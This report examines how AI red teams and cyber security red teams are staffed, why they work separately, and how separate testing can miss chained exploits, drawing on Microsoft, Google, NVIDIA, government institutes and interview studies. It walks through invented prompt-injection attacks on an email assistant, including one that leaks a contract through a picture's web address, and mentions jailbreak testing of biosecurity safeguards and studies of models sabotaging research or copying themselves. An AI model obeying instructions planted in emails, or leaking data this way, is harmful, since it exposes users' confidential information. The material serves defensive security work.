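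The gifts seem to be small. *Professor Emily Tseng's lab receives support through Microsoft's new AI safety initiative* (Pistorius, 2026) reports that the University of Washington received $25,000, and NYU (2026) reports the same amount for its Alignment Research Group. If all 18 labs received that much, the total would be $450,000. The labs can spend the money as they like, and Microsoft says it doesn't want to steer their research towards its products. The gifts may lead to useful research, but only the network of specialists would change who tests Microsoft's systems. The announcement doesn't include the number of specialists who have joined or details of how Microsoft will pay them.

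### NVIDIA and Google

NVIDIA also has a mixed AI red team. An older introduction to the team describes it as offensive security professionals and data scientists within the company's information security organisation. NVIDIA divides an assessment into phases and suggests who could handle each one. Existing security testers can do the reconnaissance and look for ordinary software flaws. Machine-learning researchers can look for weaknesses in the model, such as leaks of training data, and responsible-AI staff can examine how people might misuse the model.

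NVIDIA prefers to have all the skills on the same team or on adjacent ones, rather than split those phases among three departments. It calls the gains in learning and effectiveness "undeniable". Its evidence is that security testers have contributed to academic papers, while data scientists have earned entries in the CVE list, the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. This suggests that the two groups learned each other's work, but it doesn't show that they found more vulnerabilities than they would have separately. The team has lasted, and NVIDIA's *AI Red Team* page lists technical articles from October and November 2025.

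NVIDIA also recommends tabletop exercises, in which staff talk through an imaginary incident. In one scenario, somebody is scanning the company's internal network from a server that hosts a language model. A security tester would recognise the scan, but may not know whether the model can run code or who is responsible for it. In another, a customer asks about personal information in a dataset after the company has already trained several models on it. A company with separate teams can use these exercises to find out, with little effort, which questions nobody can answer.

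Google keeps its teams separate and brings them together for particular operations. *How Google Does It* (Fabian and Rosenblatt, 2026) describes a traditional red team, a dedicated AI Red Team, and a group in Trust and Safety that tests for abusive content. The AI Red Team uses that group's findings, attack research from Google DeepMind (the company's AI laboratory), and reports about real attackers from threat-intelligence teams such as Mandiant.

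Google's two red teams don't divide neatly into model specialists and threat modellers, because the AI Red Team does its own threat modelling at the start of each exercise. The AI team sometimes lacks a way into the company's internal systems. If it wanted to imitate an attacker who tampers with the training data for an email assistant, the traditional red team could break into an employee's computer and move through the network to the training data. The AI team could then work out which changes would plant a backdoor. Google says the teams regularly collaborate in broadly this way, but it doesn't say how often.

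In *AI red teaming tradecraft*, a 2023 DEF CON talk, Brunner, Fabian and colleagues described how Google decided which teams to use in three situations. They suggested that a classic red team might be enough for a machine-learning service that developers reach through a programming interface. When Google was developing a model, a classic red team would test the computers and the software supply chain, a machine-learning red team would work with researchers to anticipate new threats, and other testers would try to make the model break specific safety policies. When Google built a model into a product, it would need all three kinds of testing.

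An email assistant falls into the last of these groups. Fabian and Rosenblatt's more recent article gives a reason for concentrating people there. They say the vast majority of AI security problems appear only when a model is part of a product and can reach sensitive information or take actions. A model on its own is rarely an attractive target unless somebody wants to steal its weights.

Google's testers also work under strict rules of engagement. They may attack only systems that Google's parent company, Alphabet, fully owns and manages. They can't bribe, threaten or coerce anyone, and they must never touch real customer data, so they create artificial accounts to attack. They log everything they do, which lets defenders tell an exercise from a real attack. Afterwards, the two sides use the log to see what the defenders missed.

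On hiring, Fabian and Rosenblatt say that an attacker's mindset is the most important asset, and that many attacks, including prompt injection, don't require a PhD in computer science or mathematics. That should encourage a company whose testers all come from security. But Google also says that its AI Red Team has the expertise to carry out complex technical attacks, so it evidently doesn't consider an attacker's mindset enough for every test.

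The skills red teams need may be changing again. *The Evolving Role of the Red Team* (Fabian, August 2026) advises red teams to build AI agents that imitate the ones attackers will use. It suggests automating one part of an exercise at a time, such as reconnaissance, and connecting the parts later. A cyber red team that follows this advice will need somebody who can build and troubleshoot agents, even when the system it attacks contains no AI.

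### Government institutes

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of NIST. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) describes CAISI's staff as scientists with expertise in machine learning and cybersecurity. CAISI's British counterpart, the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), was a partner in the work with OpenAI and Anthropic.

OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how, in July 2025, a CAISI team with expertise in cybersecurity and AI agent security tested ChatGPT Agent, a product that can operate a computer on a user's behalf. Early access helped the team understand how the product worked, and they later attacked the released version. They found two new vulnerabilities and showed how an attacker could exploit them by combining conventional hacking with an attack on the model. OpenAI fixed the vulnerabilities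 within one business day of receiving the report.

Starting in May 2025, a UK AISI team that combined AI red teaming with knowledge of biosecurity tried to get past the safeguards against using OpenAI's models to make biological weapons. The team looked for universal jailbreaks, which work on many requests. OpenAI gave the team unreleased versions of the safeguards, models with some of the guardrails removed, and the reasoning text of the models that monitor conversations. OpenAI also switched off the system that would normally have banned the testers' accounts.

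UK AISI and OpenAI met roughly once a week. UK AISI would attack a prototype, OpenAI would strengthen it, and UK AISI would try again. The testers produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. In response, OpenAI changed parts of the product, corrected how it enforced its policies and trained some of its filters further. In certain configurations, harmful material could get in or out without passing through any filter, so some problems had nothing to do with a model's judgement.

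OpenAI says that UK AISI considered the safeguards substantially stronger by the end. The account comes from the company whose product the institute was testing, and it doesn't compare this arrangement with any other. It does show why a model specialist alone would have struggled, since the work needed one person to recognise which biological information was dangerous and another to notice the route that bypassed the filters.

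UK AISI has several groups with different specialities. Its red team includes a misuse sub-team. According to *Expression of Interest*, a recruitment notice, this sub-team tests safeguards and develops automated attacks. Other members of the red team study the loss of human control over AI, including whether a model might sabotage research or try to copy itself off its developer's computers. Another team deals with chemical and biological risks.

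Private companies can't easily reproduce some of the expertise needed to test for national security risks. When Microsoft, Google and xAI agreed to give the US and UK governments access to their models for testing, Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, said that tests for these risks depend on knowledge "uniquely held" by CAISI, UK AISI and the agencies they work with (ITPro, *Microsoft joins competitors in handing over AI models for advanced testing*). Microsoft and CAISI are also developing shared test methods. Microsoft says in *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* (2026) that this work will build on its own red team's research and tools.

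### Outside firms, experts and crowds

Trail of Bits, an American security firm, says in *AI/ML Security and Safety* that cryptographers, application security engineers and systems specialists join its machine-learning team on every AI project. The firm argues that failures occur where these fields meet, and that a review by only one kind of specialist misses them. The source is a sales page and doesn't report a comparison that would support the argument.

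The page lists two public AI projects, both from 2023, with unusually concrete figures for effort. Trail of Bits spent four person-weeks reviewing YOLOv7, which detects objects in images, and two reviewing SafeTensors, a file format for storing model weights. If one person from each of the four groups had shared the SafeTensors review equally, each would have had two and a half working days. A mixed team can therefore spend very little time on a given part of a system, so a client should ask about hours as well as job titles.

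The deliverables matter to the client as much as who is on the team. Trail of Bits says it provides working demonstrations of each attack, tests the client can keep running, and a retest after the fixes. That would suit a small company whose email assistant changes every month, because the company could repeat many of the tests after the specialists left.

Developers also recruit individual experts to examine a single risk. In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) reviewed six public cases of AI red teaming from the early years of chatbots, involving Microsoft, OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the DEF CON contest. They found three kinds of team, and that a team's membership affected which risks it examined.

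| Team | Limits on the work | Access to the model | What it tended to examine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts chosen for their knowledge of a subject | Fewer limits on time and computing power | Usually a programming interface, sometimes a version without guardrails | A range of risks, in more detail |
| Crowdworkers or people at a public event | A time limit for each person or task | A programming interface only | Risks where a successful attack was easy |
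| Language models that generate attacks | The number of prompts and the cost of computing | Usually full access to the model's parameters | Offensive replies similar to those in existing datasets |

The expert teams included people who knew about national security, healthcare, law or AI alignment (getting a model to do what people intend). One of Anthropic's exercises focused on national security risks. Some crowdworkers, by contrast, kept returning to the same kind of harm because it was easy to produce. Hiring more would not necessarily have solved this, since they would have had the same incentive.

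Feffer and colleagues do not define any of the three types by a background in security engineering, which fits with the early focus on what a chatbot would say. This omission doesn't prove that the companies neglected the surrounding software, because the review relied on what they had disclosed and they may have tested it privately. The three types also describe earlier practice. CAISI's 2025 work, for instance, doesn't fit well into any of them, because the team attacked an agent and the software around it.

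Organisations can also find outside testers through competitions. CAISI worked on one with the company Gray Swan, and NIST reports that some of the winning attacks worked across several models and scenarios. Attacks that beat the more robust models were particularly likely to work on weaker ones, but the reverse was not true. A developer might therefore learn more from a few testers who can break a strong model than from many who can break only a weak one.

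Some capable testers don't test AI systems for a living. NVIDIA describes an interview study, *Summon a demon and bind it*, in which researchers spoke to dozens of people who attack language models, including hobbyists and artists as well as security professionals and scientists. An organisation that recruits only through conventional job titles could overlook some of them.

### What job adverts ask for

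Recent British adverts show some of the differences between model-side and security-side jobs. On the model side, UK AISI advertised for an *(Alignment) Research Engineer/Research Scientist* with at least one substantial research project in AI safety, security or alignment, and experience of engineering and designing experiments. The successful applicant would turn an abstract worry, such as a model deceiving its developers, into a testable hypothesis. The institute was hiring at every level from junior to principal.

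The security-side example is a job advert for an offensive security engineer at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI. The engineer would build and run the systems, tools and test environments for a unit that studies new ways of using AI in cyberattacks. The unit belongs to a government programme on AI security, but the job is about attacking with AI rather than testing an AI product, so the comparison is imperfect. One advert also can't show what security testers in general need to know about models.

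Alignment researchers and security engineers both need strong engineering skills. The researchers use them to build experiments that find out why a model behaves as it does, while the security engineers use them to build tools that make an attack work.

Some employers have looked for people from both fields. The UK AI Security Institute's latest advert for its misuse team, *Misuse Red Team*, was open to research engineers and research scientists, with a deadline of 30 September 2026. An older advert from the institute, which survives as a copy on a jobs website, was more explicit about recruiting outside AI. It invited people with experience of attacking or protecting language models, as well as security researchers who had worked on computers, hardware or web policy. This suggests the institute expected at least some security specialists to learn about models on the job.

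For certain risks, a candidate's personal history matters as well as her skills. UK AISI's *Expression of Interest* notice for its chemical and biological team lists salaries of £65,000 to £145,000 and requires Developed Vetting, a high level of British security clearance. Applicants must have lived in the UK for at least five of the previous ten years, including one continuous period of twelve months. These requirements rule out many foreign specialists, however well they understand models or biology, so a government team may have to seek expertise from people it can't hire.

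### Who should test, according to laws and guidance

Few rules specify who must be on a testing team. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning the most capable and widely influential ones, to carry out and document adversarial testing, but it doesn't prescribe the testers' qualifications. A small company that pays for access to one of these models to run an email assistant doesn't take on this duty just by using it.

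The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI calls for evaluation teams that combine technical knowledge of AI with knowledge of the risk being tested. It also calls for these teams to have suitable access to the model, which can include gradients, internal activations and a version with the fewest safeguards, depending on the test. Independent outside evaluators are also expected, with some exceptions. Signing the Code is voluntary. Developers who sign can use it to show that they comply with the EU AI Act, while those who don't must meet the Act's requirements by other means.

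American guidance is mostly voluntary. The 2023 executive order on AI described red teaming as work usually done by dedicated teams using adversarial methods, but Feffer and colleagues objected that the order did not say who else should take part or what resources they should have. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. NIST's 2024 guidance on generative AI risks, which is still useful as advice, recommends teams with varied backgrounds and knowledge of the setting in which people will use the system.

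The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) has argued that AI red teaming should build on established methods for testing software. This favours involving existing security testers, though they aren't necessarily model specialists. The NICE framework, an American catalogue of cybersecurity tasks and skills, now includes AI security as an area of competence. Private employers can choose whether to use the catalogue when writing job descriptions.

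OWASP, a non-profit that publishes advice on software security, has a guide to red teaming generative AI that covers the model, its implementation, the wider system and its behaviour in use. A team that followed the whole guide would need expertise in both models and threat modelling, whatever its members' job titles.

Feffer and colleagues offer a more practical starting point with a list of questions for an owner to settle before a test. The questions cover how expertise is distributed across the team, how many members come from outside, what the team might overlook, what incentives its members have, and whether the testers' time, computing power and access resemble an attacker's. For the email assistant, the answers might show that five team members can write jailbreaks but nobody has checked who can read the mail server.

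### What organisations don't disclose

These arrangements are hard to compare without headcounts and budgets. Microsoft reports its red team's number of operations and the languages the team speaks, but its published descriptions of the team don't give a headcount or a budget. Google and NVIDIA don't give them in their introductions either. The AI Security Institute says it has over 100 technical staff, but that figure includes people who don't do security testing.

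In the cases that Feffer and colleagues reviewed, developers usually disclosed what they spent on crowdworkers, such as hourly pay, but not what they spent on experts. This makes it hard to tell whether a small company could afford the kind of expert team a large developer describes.

Some secrecy is justified. The AI Security Institute says it can't publish all its methods and research objectives because the work is sensitive. Publishing team sizes would probably reveal less, but it could still show attackers which risks receive little attention.

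It is also unclear how often model specialists and threat modellers work together. Microsoft's red team publishes the share of its operations each year that looked for safety problems and the share that looked for security problems. But a security problem can be in the model, the software or both, so these figures don't show how often the work was joint. Google says only that its two red teams work together regularly. OpenAI and UK AISI met roughly weekly, but as developer and tester, and their meetings don't show how often model specialists and threat modellers planned an attack together.

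## How separately do the two groups work, and what keeps them apart?

Published research on AI red teaming and on cyber red teaming barely overlaps. It is harder to tell how separately the testers work day to day, because organisations publish few of their assessments and most people interviewed in the main studies were on the AI side.

### What the published papers cover

In 2025 the Software Engineering Institute, a government-funded research centre at Carnegie Mellon University, published *What Can GenAI Red-Teaming Learn from Cyber Red-Teaming?*, a review of 99 papers on AI red teaming and 69 on cyber red teaming. The reviewers recorded which stages of an assessment each paper mentioned. Sinha and colleagues, most of whom also worked on the review, report that all the AI papers described an attack on an AI component and none of the cyber papers did. No AI paper mentioned pre-engagement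 (agreeing scope and rules with the system's owner), scanning, vulnerability analysis or an attack on ordinary software. Sinha and colleagues conclude that the two communities work mostly independently, each with its own researchers, conferences and resources.

Adversa AI's *What Can Generative AI Red Teaming Learn from Cyber Red Teaming*, a security vendor's summary of the review, reports that 93 of the 99 AI papers dealt only with direct prompt attacks. About 5% looked at the databases from which a model retrieves documents, 1% at the pipelines that supply training data, and none at the infrastructure that runs the model. The summary also gives the share of jailbreaking attacks as 85%, which doesn't obviously fit with 93 of 99, so these figures are best treated as approximate. If they are roughly right, hardly any of this research would help the owner of our email assistant, whose main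 worry is a stranger's email.

The review counts only what papers report, and organisations do a lot of work they never publish. A researcher who publishes a new jailbreak has often tested a public model on her own initiative, so she had no client to agree a scope with and no network to scan. How the reviewers sorted the papers could also have produced part of the result. If they counted a paper as AI red teaming because it attacked a model, the cyber group would contain few such attacks, however often cyber red teams carried them out. The summary by Sinha and colleagues doesn't explain how the reviewers selected or sorted the papers, so it is unclear how much this affected the result.

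Some published work doesn't fit the pattern. Microsoft's AI red team got in through an outdated video library, and CAISI's testers combined the two kinds of attack on ChatGPT Agent. The two groups are probably more separate in print than inside the largest organisations. There is little evidence either way about smaller ones.

### What testers say about their work

Ren, Cheon and Li (2025), in *Organization Matters*, interviewed 17 people in China who did red teaming for generative AI or worked closely with it. Five were university researchers, five were internal red teamers at technology companies, and three were engineers who did red teaming on top of another job. The others were two outsourced testers, a product manager and an outside expert on risk. The participants' average age was 26, and more than half had under a year's experience of red teaming. The interviewers recruited them through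 social networks and personal referrals, and left out people whose work didn't concern harm to users.

The 17 interviewees disagreed about what red teaming was, and their definitions tended to vary with their employer. The two outsourced testers described imitating hackers to find flaws in networks and systems. People inside technology companies talked more about how a system and its users responded, and the risk expert compared the job to content moderation. This disagreement doesn't show whether people with different definitions ever worked together.

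*Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 22 people who had built or reused datasets of hostile prompts. All had a background in computer science, and 15 were PhD students. Twenty treated red teaming as a search problem, in which the tester looks through a vast number of possible prompts for ones that make the model misbehave. The other two treated it as detecting inappropriate content, a familiar task in language processing. Nineteen worked only on single-turn attacks, where the tester sends one message and examines one reply. An attack on the email assistant can take several steps, because the assistant has to read the stranger's message, search the mailbox and then send something.

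The sample partly explains why so little of this work resembled security testing. The researchers excluded projects on security exploits when recruiting, and only three of the 16 industry practitioners they invited agreed to take part. The study is good evidence of how researchers who build prompt datasets think, but much weaker evidence of how professional testers think.

*Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (2026) cites an older study of 72 participants. In that study, Boenisch and colleagues concluded that machine-learning practitioners knew little about security and privacy threats because their employers put functionality ahead of security.

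Interviews document late testing, small teams and pressure to go easy on the defenders, all of which could help keep the two groups apart. Several other explanations come mainly from Sinha and colleagues, who are arguing a position and rely partly on earlier criticism of AI red teaming. None of these studies tested whether removing an obstacle made the two groups work together more, so even a well-documented problem may not be what separates them.

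### What counts as a vulnerability

A security engineer usually expects a vulnerability to be in a specific place, where someone can find and correct it. Sinha and colleagues observe that common software flaws tend to result from specific, isolated mistakes, such as failing to clean up input or setting access controls wrongly. A model specialist may also use the word "vulnerability" for a tendency that isn't caused by a faulty line of code, such as the email assistant's tendency to follow instructions in the text it reads.

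The two groups can also disagree about severity. According to Sinha and colleagues, cyber red teams mostly consider harm to the organisation, such as lost money or a damaged reputation. AI testers often consider harm to users or society as well. If the email assistant writes an abusive summary of a message, an AI red team may rate that as serious, while a security team may close the report because nobody crossed a security boundary. If the assistant has permission to read every mailbox in the company, the security team will object, but a tester who scores only the model's replies won't record a problem.

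For some of the testers Ren and colleagues interviewed, a manager or regulator had decided in advance what would count as a finding. One tester checked a social media bot's comments against lists of banned keywords, and his team discussed only those words. The risk expert received a list of four to five thousand sensitive terms, compiled by government agencies and firms that monitor online opinion, and wrote prompts to see whether a government chatbot would produce them. Someone testing this way could finish the job without asking who might attack the system. When the interviewers asked testers whom they were protecting, the answers ranged from teenagers to "only consumers" of one shopping platform.

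Official definitions don't settle how separately the two groups work. CISA's *AI Red Teaming* defines AI red teaming as a third-party evaluation of safety and security, which seems to exclude the in-house teams at Microsoft, Google and NVIDIA. CSET notes that red-teaming practices vary widely and have few established standards. Its advice to test designers focuses on the threat model and the choice of software tools.

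The usual remedy is for the groups to write one threat model together. Sinha and colleagues recommend making it as specific as possible, and basing its profiles of likely attackers on intelligence about real attacks and on the system's own records. With a shared threat model, the groups would at least discover their disagreement about the abusive summary before testing starts. The differences in meaning are well documented, but the claim that they keep the two groups apart is only an assertion. The remedy is based on experience in cybersecurity rather than on a trial with mixed teams.

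### One prompt injection, filed twice

Suppose a tester plants an email telling the assistant to forward the latest invoice to an outside address. She tries it 20 times, resetting the mailbox each time, and the assistant obeys once. The two records below are invented, but each is written the way its field usually records a test.

| Entry | Model specialist's record | Threat modeller's record |
|---|---|---|
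| Title | Prompt injection through incoming email | Outsider can obtain a user's invoices |
| Result | Attack success rate of 5% (1 of 20) | An invoice left the company |
| Conditions | Model version, system prompt, sampling settings, wording of the email | Attacker needs only the user's address; the assistant can send mail without approval |
| Severity | Low, compared with attacks that work 60% of the time | High, because the data is confidential and the attacker needs no account |
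| Proposed repair | Train the model on similar attacks | Require the user's approval before mail goes to a new address |
| Test of the repair | Measure the success rate again | Follow the steps and check that the attack fails |

Both records are accurate, and either could lead the company to ignore the problem. The model specialist's result may be hard to notice in an average. If her test set contains 200 injections and she tries each one 20 times, this success is one in 4,000 attempts and adds 0.025 percentage points to the overall rate. The threat modeller's report goes to an engineer, who follows the steps three times. If the true rate is 5% and the tries are independent, he has an 86% chance of seeing no failure, and he may close the report because he can't reproduce the fault.

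The 5% figure is also very uncertain. One success in 20 independent tries is compatible with a true rate from about 0.1% to 25% (95% confidence interval). At 0.1% an attacker would need a great many emails, while at 25% four emails would give her a better than even chance of success. This evidence is too weak for the specialist to rate the attack as low or for the threat modeller to assume that it works reliably.

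Checking a repair takes more tries than either group might expect. Suppose the company wants to show, with 95% confidence, that the attack now succeeds less than a fraction p of the time. If every try fails, the number of tries n has to satisfy:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

For p = 1%, that means 299 failed attacks in a row. The approval rule is easier to check because ordinary software enforces it. The tester doesn't have to get the model to misbehave. She can make the assistant try to send mail and see whether any is sent without approval. But people who approve dozens of messages a day may stop reading them.

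A joint record would keep the threat modeller's title and add the specialist's count, with the number of tries and the range of uncertainty. It would also include a full log of the successful run, so that the engineer could believe the attack without seeing it happen. Sinha and colleagues recommend building logging and reproducibility into testing tools, and varying test conditions at random to capture uncertain behaviour. Public events have also moved in this direction. CSET (2024) reports that the AI red-teaming event at that year's DEF CON tried to simulate a realistic evaluation and was more procedural than the 2023 contest, which had focused on prompt hacking.

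Models behave partly at random, but the interview studies don't give a figure for how often security teams reject AI findings for this reason. Security engineers have some experience with intermittent faults, because certain ordinary bugs appear only when two processes happen to interfere with each other, so they may need better records more than a new way of thinking.

### Flaws that nobody can patch

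Security teams organise much of their work around patches. Someone reports a flaw, the owner fixes it, the finder publishes the details, and users update their software. This process has no obvious point at which to close a report that the email assistant's model sometimes follows instructions from strangers. The owner can make this less likely, but the report may stay open for as long as the product exists.

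The lack of fixes for many model weaknesses is well documented, but it is a less convincing explanation for the separation, because security engineers already manage flaws they can't remove. Sinha and colleagues give the example of Spectre, a class of vulnerabilities in modern processors that has no general patch. Another is the Border Gateway Protocol, which networks use to tell one another where to send internet traffic, and which is inherently insecure but too widely used to replace. The industry responds by patching particular exploits where it can, adding safeguards that make attacks harder, and combining several defences so that one failure isn't enough for an attack to succeed.

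Security teams already use one catalogue, CWE, for general types of weakness and another, the CVE list, for specific vulnerabilities. Sinha and colleagues' advice to list each working attack under a broader class follows the same division. The company could then close the entry for the invoice email while keeping the class on record.

They also argued in 2025 that AI systems aren't yet locked into insecure designs the way the internet is locked into its routing protocol, so owners can still choose designs that don't need the model to be perfectly secure. This becomes less true each time a company gives an assistant broad permissions and its customers come to rely on them.

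A flaw that nobody can fix may also be unwelcome for reasons that have little to do with filing. One of Ren and colleagues' interviewees tested weather-prediction software that used AI. His team got into the back end, paused the sensors linked to the AI system, and found that the defenders couldn't repair the underlying weakness. Managers first thought the team's invented weather disasters might make good social media promotion, but they later ordered the attacks to stop, and the testers disabled the monitoring features that the attacks relied on. This is one man's account, but it suggests that managers may resist a finding most strongly when the people who built the system can't fix it.

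### Access and tools

A model's weights are valuable and easy to copy, so developers rarely give them to outsiders. Testers end up working where they have access, which may put model specialists and threat modellers in different companies. The company that runs the email assistant can give a threat modeller its source code and list of permissions, but if it rents the model, it has no weights to share. The model's developer can let its own specialists examine the weights, but it doesn't control the customer's mailbox.

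It is well established that access to models is limited, and Casper and colleagues made this central to their case for better audits. It is reasonable to infer that these limits separate the two groups, though the interviews don't test this directly. The interviews do show that access changes the method. A researcher in Ren and colleagues' study uses optimisation algorithms to generate prompts when he has white-box access, and has to use query-only methods when he doesn't. Querying commercial models also costs money, and one person interviewed by Alvarado Garcia and colleagues stressed efficient search because large experiments become expensive.

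Developers have tried temporary access as a remedy. OpenAI, for example, gave UK AISI versions of its models with some guardrails removed. This helped people who study safeguards, but it would help a threat modeller only if the developer also explained where the guardrails sit and what can bypass them. OpenAI's testers did discover those details.

Differences in tools also keep the two groups apart. Cyber red teams can start from Kali Linux, an operating system with a large collection of attack programs, or Metasploit, a framework for running many different exploits. Sinha and colleagues argue that AI red teaming has nothing comparable. They describe most of its tools as research code that nobody maintains regularly and that focuses on the model while ignoring much of the software around it. A prompt-testing program might therefore report that an AI assistant obeyed a hidden instruction,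 but a person would still have to work out whether an attacker could use that to reach a file server.

The interviews support part of this complaint. Eleven of the 15 red teamers whom Ren and colleagues asked about automated tools had high hopes for them but didn't rely on the ones available, calling them inaccurate, poor in performance or badly matched to their needs. One said that people still had to review some harmful content by hand because the tools couldn't judge it. These complaints are about quality and don't show that the problem was a lack of connections between AI tools and security tools.

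Sinha and colleagues want developers to make the two kinds of tool work together, so that a security team with little AI knowledge can run tests that specialists designed. Microsoft's PyRIT already partly does this. Open-source tools change quickly, so a company deciding how to staff a test now should check whether a criticism from 2025 still applies to the current ones.

### What each field rewards

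Researchers who treat red teaming as a search judge it by its results. The people Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed mainly used attack success rate, coverage of the possible prompts, and diversity among the successful prompts. These measures let researchers compare a new method with an old one on a public dataset, which helps them show that theirs is better. Finding that the email assistant has too many permissions might protect a company, but it wouldn't improve a score on that dataset.

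Model specialists also care about technical novelty. One interviewee with a background in machine learning said he didn't particularly like work on rewriting prompts because he felt it contributed little "in terms of technology". A threat modeller may value such work, since an old trick that still works is easy for an attacker to use and therefore important. Cyber red teams are used to dealing with easy weaknesses first, reasoning that attackers do the same.

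Sinha and colleagues repeat a sharper criticism of jailbreak research, that some researchers pursue small gains in attack success rate without checking whether an attacker could get the same material from a web search. For example, if a new method raises the rate from 60% to 65% on a set of forbidden questions that a search engine can already answer, the attacker gains nothing. The improvement could still matter if the method also helped with prompt injections, where the attacker may want something a search engine doesn't have, such as a private invoice.

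The evidence for the preference for success rates comes from a sample of researchers, most of them students. The preference may be weaker among testers whose employers care whether a product is safe to sell. Not everyone in the sample cared only about attacks. One participant complained that many attack methods capture only narrow behaviours, and wanted ways to find and repair problems at scale.

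Sinha and colleagues advise testers to rank weaknesses by how much damage they could do and how likely someone is to exploit them. This is sensible, but it doesn't change what universities and conferences reward. Giving people credit in both fields, as has happened on NVIDIA's mixed team, might do more to bring the two groups together.

### Late testing, small teams and managers

The best-documented obstacles are organisational. Eleven participants in Ren and colleagues' study described red teaming that began after developers had built the software, and four described it beginning just before public release. By then, a problem that takes a lot of work to fix could delay the launch. One tester of a virtual try-on app said the team came under a lot of pressure when early results fell short of Apple's App Store standard, and her colleagues joked that the product director and the red team were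 always on opposing sides.

Late testing also makes it harder to combine the two groups' expertise. A threat modeller is most useful while developers are still deciding which permissions the email assistant will have and whether it can send mail unprompted. A model specialist who arrives in the final week can show that the assistant follows hidden instructions, but developers made the decision that makes this dangerous months earlier. The link between late testing and the groups' separation is an inference, because Ren and colleagues studied relations between testers and the rest of the company, not between the two kinds of tester.

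Managers sometimes wanted the testers to fail. An outsourced tester said that on the fifth day of an exercise, his boss hinted that they should let the defenders, known as the blue team, win. The team testing the weather software said its own leaders wanted the same. In one government project, six junior red teamers faced 17 senior engineers, and another red team consisted of four part-time interns. Such junior testers may struggle to get the problems they find fixed, let alone ask for a second team's time.

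Commercial pressure and regulation can also keep the two groups apart. An interviewee at an e-commerce company said her employer would settle for being the second least compliant company in its industry. She expected regulators to go after the worst offender and thought the safest company would give its customers poorer service. A firm with this attitude will pay for the tests that a regulator checks, which are unlikely to include a joint exercise on an unusual route into the mailbox.

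These accounts come from a small, young group in one country, several of whom tested for lists of terms that the government considered sensitive. The accounts are detailed enough to show that the problems occur, but not to show how common the problems are elsewhere. In the British and American work with OpenAI, by contrast, testers had access before release and the company fixed the problems they found.

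Ren and colleagues recommend bringing red teaming into the whole development process. One of their interviewees said this could make internal testers less creative, because those who know how developers trained a model tend to look for faults along the same lines. To avoid familiar ideas, another tester's manager told the team to skip any strategy already documented online, assuming that engineers would have fixed the weakness. That assumption is risky because so many model weaknesses have no fix. A threat modeller from outside the product team might be a better source of fresh ideas, because she would start from what an attacker wants and could still use old methods where they work.

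### Disclosure and legal protection

Rules of engagement normally give a professional cyber red team legal protection. People who find flaws on their own can often use coordinated vulnerability disclosure, in which the finder tells the affected organisation privately and allows time for a fix before publishing. Sinha and colleagues report that the usage policies of leading AI providers often give good-faith researchers no such legal protection. A security professional wary of legal risk may therefore decide not to test the model, even when her client's product depends on it.

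They also blame researchers, who often skip standard disclosure practices. According to Adversa AI, eight of the 99 AI papers in the Software Engineering Institute's review reported responsible disclosure. Some of the other researchers may have told the developers without mentioning it in the paper, and some may have tested models for which they saw no obvious person to tell. The figure is therefore stronger evidence of a difference in reporting than of a difference in conduct.

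As remedies, Sinha and colleagues suggest bug bounties, which pay people for reporting flaws, and exemptions for research. They also want the owner and the testers to agree in advance on who will contact other affected companies and when the testers may publish. For the email assistant, the agreement should cover who tells the model's developer, because the company that runs the assistant may be able to change only the permissions.

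Some people want separate disclosure centres and bounty programmes for AI, with rules designed for flaws that have no patch and may affect several developers at once. Sinha and colleagues oppose this, because attackers don't care whether a weakness is in the AI or in the software. A separate centre could still be useful for a jailbreak that works on many models. It would be awkward for the invoice attack, which requires both that the model follow the attacker's instructions and that it have permission to send mail. The tester would have to file two reports, and the people reading each might reasonably conclude that the real problem was the one described in the other.

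### People who know both

None of these studies counted the people who have both kinds of expertise, though they are widely assumed to be scarce. Among the 22 practitioners that Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed, 14 described themselves as experts in language models or language processing, seven in safety or security, and four in machine learning or reinforcement learning. The categories overlap, and "safety or security" can mean studying how a model refuses requests, so the seven may include people who have never tested a network. Because the study excluded security exploits, its sample is a poor guide to how many people have both kinds of expertise.

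Teams can also lose expertise they already have. One of Ren and colleagues' interviewees said that men on her team who were uncomfortable labelling AI-generated pornography had left or moved to other work. She said managers then gave more of this labelling to women, whom they thought less likely to quit. Most of the companies in the study offered no formal psychological support. A team that loses people this way will struggle to build up knowledge of models or security, and experienced security engineers may not want to join it.

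One form of training is the capture-the-flag contest, in which participants attack a practice system to find a hidden piece of text. *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* considers whether people in industry use capture-the-flag platforms to teach themselves about attacks on machine learning. A company could build a contest around a copy of its own email assistant, with a fake contract as the hidden text. If finding the contract required both a prompt injection and a badly set permission, participants from each field would have a practical reason to ask the other for help.

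A company may not need many people who know both fields. Majumdar and colleagues recommend teams from several functions that examine technical and social weaknesses together. For the invoice attack, one person could estimate how often the model follows the attacker's instructions and another could check what the assistant is allowed to send, if each understood the other's report well enough to notice when their findings are related.

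## Does separate testing miss chained exploits?

Separate testing can miss a chained exploit because two teams may each find a minor weakness without anyone working out what an attacker could do with both. Researchers have demonstrated working chains in products from Microsoft and OpenAI, but it is much less clear that the companies missed them because their testers worked separately.

### How two minor findings become a serious one

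In an invented example, one team tests the email assistant's model and another tests the software around it. The model team finds that hidden instructions in an email can make the assistant add a picture to its summary, with text from the user's other messages in the picture's web address. This works in 5% of attempts. The team rates it as minor because the text only appears on the user's own screen. The software team finds that the mail program automatically loads any picture in a summary. It also rates this as minor, because only the assistant writes summaries and an outsider can't choose the pictures.

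An attacker who knew about both flaws could steal the draft contract by sending an email that made the assistant put part of the contract in a picture's address. The mail program would then send that text to the attacker's server when it requested the picture. Each team's rating relied on an assumption about the part it hadn't tested. The model team assumed that nothing on the screen would leave the computer, and the software team assumed that the assistant wouldn't write what a stranger told it to.

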